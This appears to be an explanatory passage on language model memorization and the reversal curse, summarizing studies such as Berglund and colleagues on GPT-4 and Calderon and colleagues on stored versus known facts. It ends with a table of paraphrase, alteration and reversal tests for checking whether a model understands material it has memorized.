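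Ghosh and colleagues trained models, including Mistral 7B, on strings from artificial languages with known grammars. When a model reached its best performance at predicting new strings, it had already memorized nearly all the training strings from a language with little regularity and a sizable share from a more regular one. With larger training sets from the more regular language, the memorization score fell, but more strings passed a fixed test of recall. Recall can therefore increase as a model learns the language better. The main experiments repeated small sets of strings many times, so the effect may be weaker for text that a model sees once in pretraining.

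### Facts that a model can give in only one direction

A model can know a fact in many wordings and still be unable to reverse it. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, when given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The real gap is larger, because they asked the reverse questions only about pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, and they counted a reverse question as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded.

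GPT-4's training to protect personal information might explain some of these failures, but Llama-1 base models, without such training, were also much better at naming parents than children. In experiments with invented facts, Berglund and colleagues tried adding 30 paraphrases of each fact, training on other facts in both orders, and enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, but none of these changes helped. The same models could answer new wordings in the original order, so success with a paraphrase doesn't imply success with a reversal.

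*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports the same problem in a newer model, Gemma-3 4B, whose reversal accuracy was near 0% after ordinary training on invented facts. The researchers then put a copy of each sentence, with some words masked, before the full sentence. The model had to predict the missing words from the rest of the sentence, and its accuracy rose to 45% on facts about fictional celebrities. Accuracy fell back to 0% when they never masked the name that the reverse question asks for. The model therefore seems to need practice at predicting that name from the rest of the fact.

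A model can fail to answer a reversed question about a real fact even when it has stored that fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model can complete the original passage or answer a question placed after it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. To count as knowing a fact, a model also has to answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two reversed. When the same two models answered without first working through intermediate steps, they failed this test on 25% to 33% of the facts.

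Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. A model with an independent 93% chance of answering each question correctly would pass all four for only 75% of the facts. A more informative result is that models were worse at producing the answer to a reverse question than to a direct one, but no worse at picking it from a list.

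This seems to conflict with Berglund and colleagues' result on invented facts, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The list of options may explain the difference. When asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model given "Oasis" as an option can start from Oasis and recall the club, which is the order it learned. Real facts are also more likely than invented ones to have appeared in both orders during training.

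### Testing with paraphrase, alteration and reversal

These results suggest three ways to follow up an exact match. Each changes something different about the question, and each failure has explanations besides a lack of understanding:

| Test | Change | Example | Another reason to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | New wording, same answer | Asking what a speaker means by "every cloud has a silver lining" after losing a job | The new wording is unclear |
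| Alteration | A detail that changes the answer | A lion that has not eaten for three days instead of three years | The altered question still seems to ask for a trick |
| Reversal | The part of the fact to supply | "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" | The model learned the fact in one order only |

A paraphrase test is most useful when the question is new. For an idiom, this means using a situation written for the test, as in the conversations by Liu and colleagues, because the model may have memorized the standard definition too. If the training corpus is open, the researcher can search it for the question and near-copies.

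An alteration has to change the riddle's answer, because a model can still produce a memorized continuation after its prompt is changed, as Huang and colleagues found with the opening of *Harry Potter*. If the answer stayed the same, the memorized one would still be correct. The researcher also needs altered versions of obscure riddles for comparison. If a model misses 50% of the altered famous riddles and 45% of equally difficult altered obscure ones, familiarity accounts for only about five percentage points of the error rate.

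When a model fails to reverse a fact, putting the fact in the prompt can show whether the problem is in understanding the relation or in storing or retrieving the fact. Li and colleagues did this with facts about celebrities' parents.

All three tests should cover both the memorized and the non-memorized group, since a model may understand texts it can't complete. The researcher should also report whether the model could think before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not otherwise give reliably, and that it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions.
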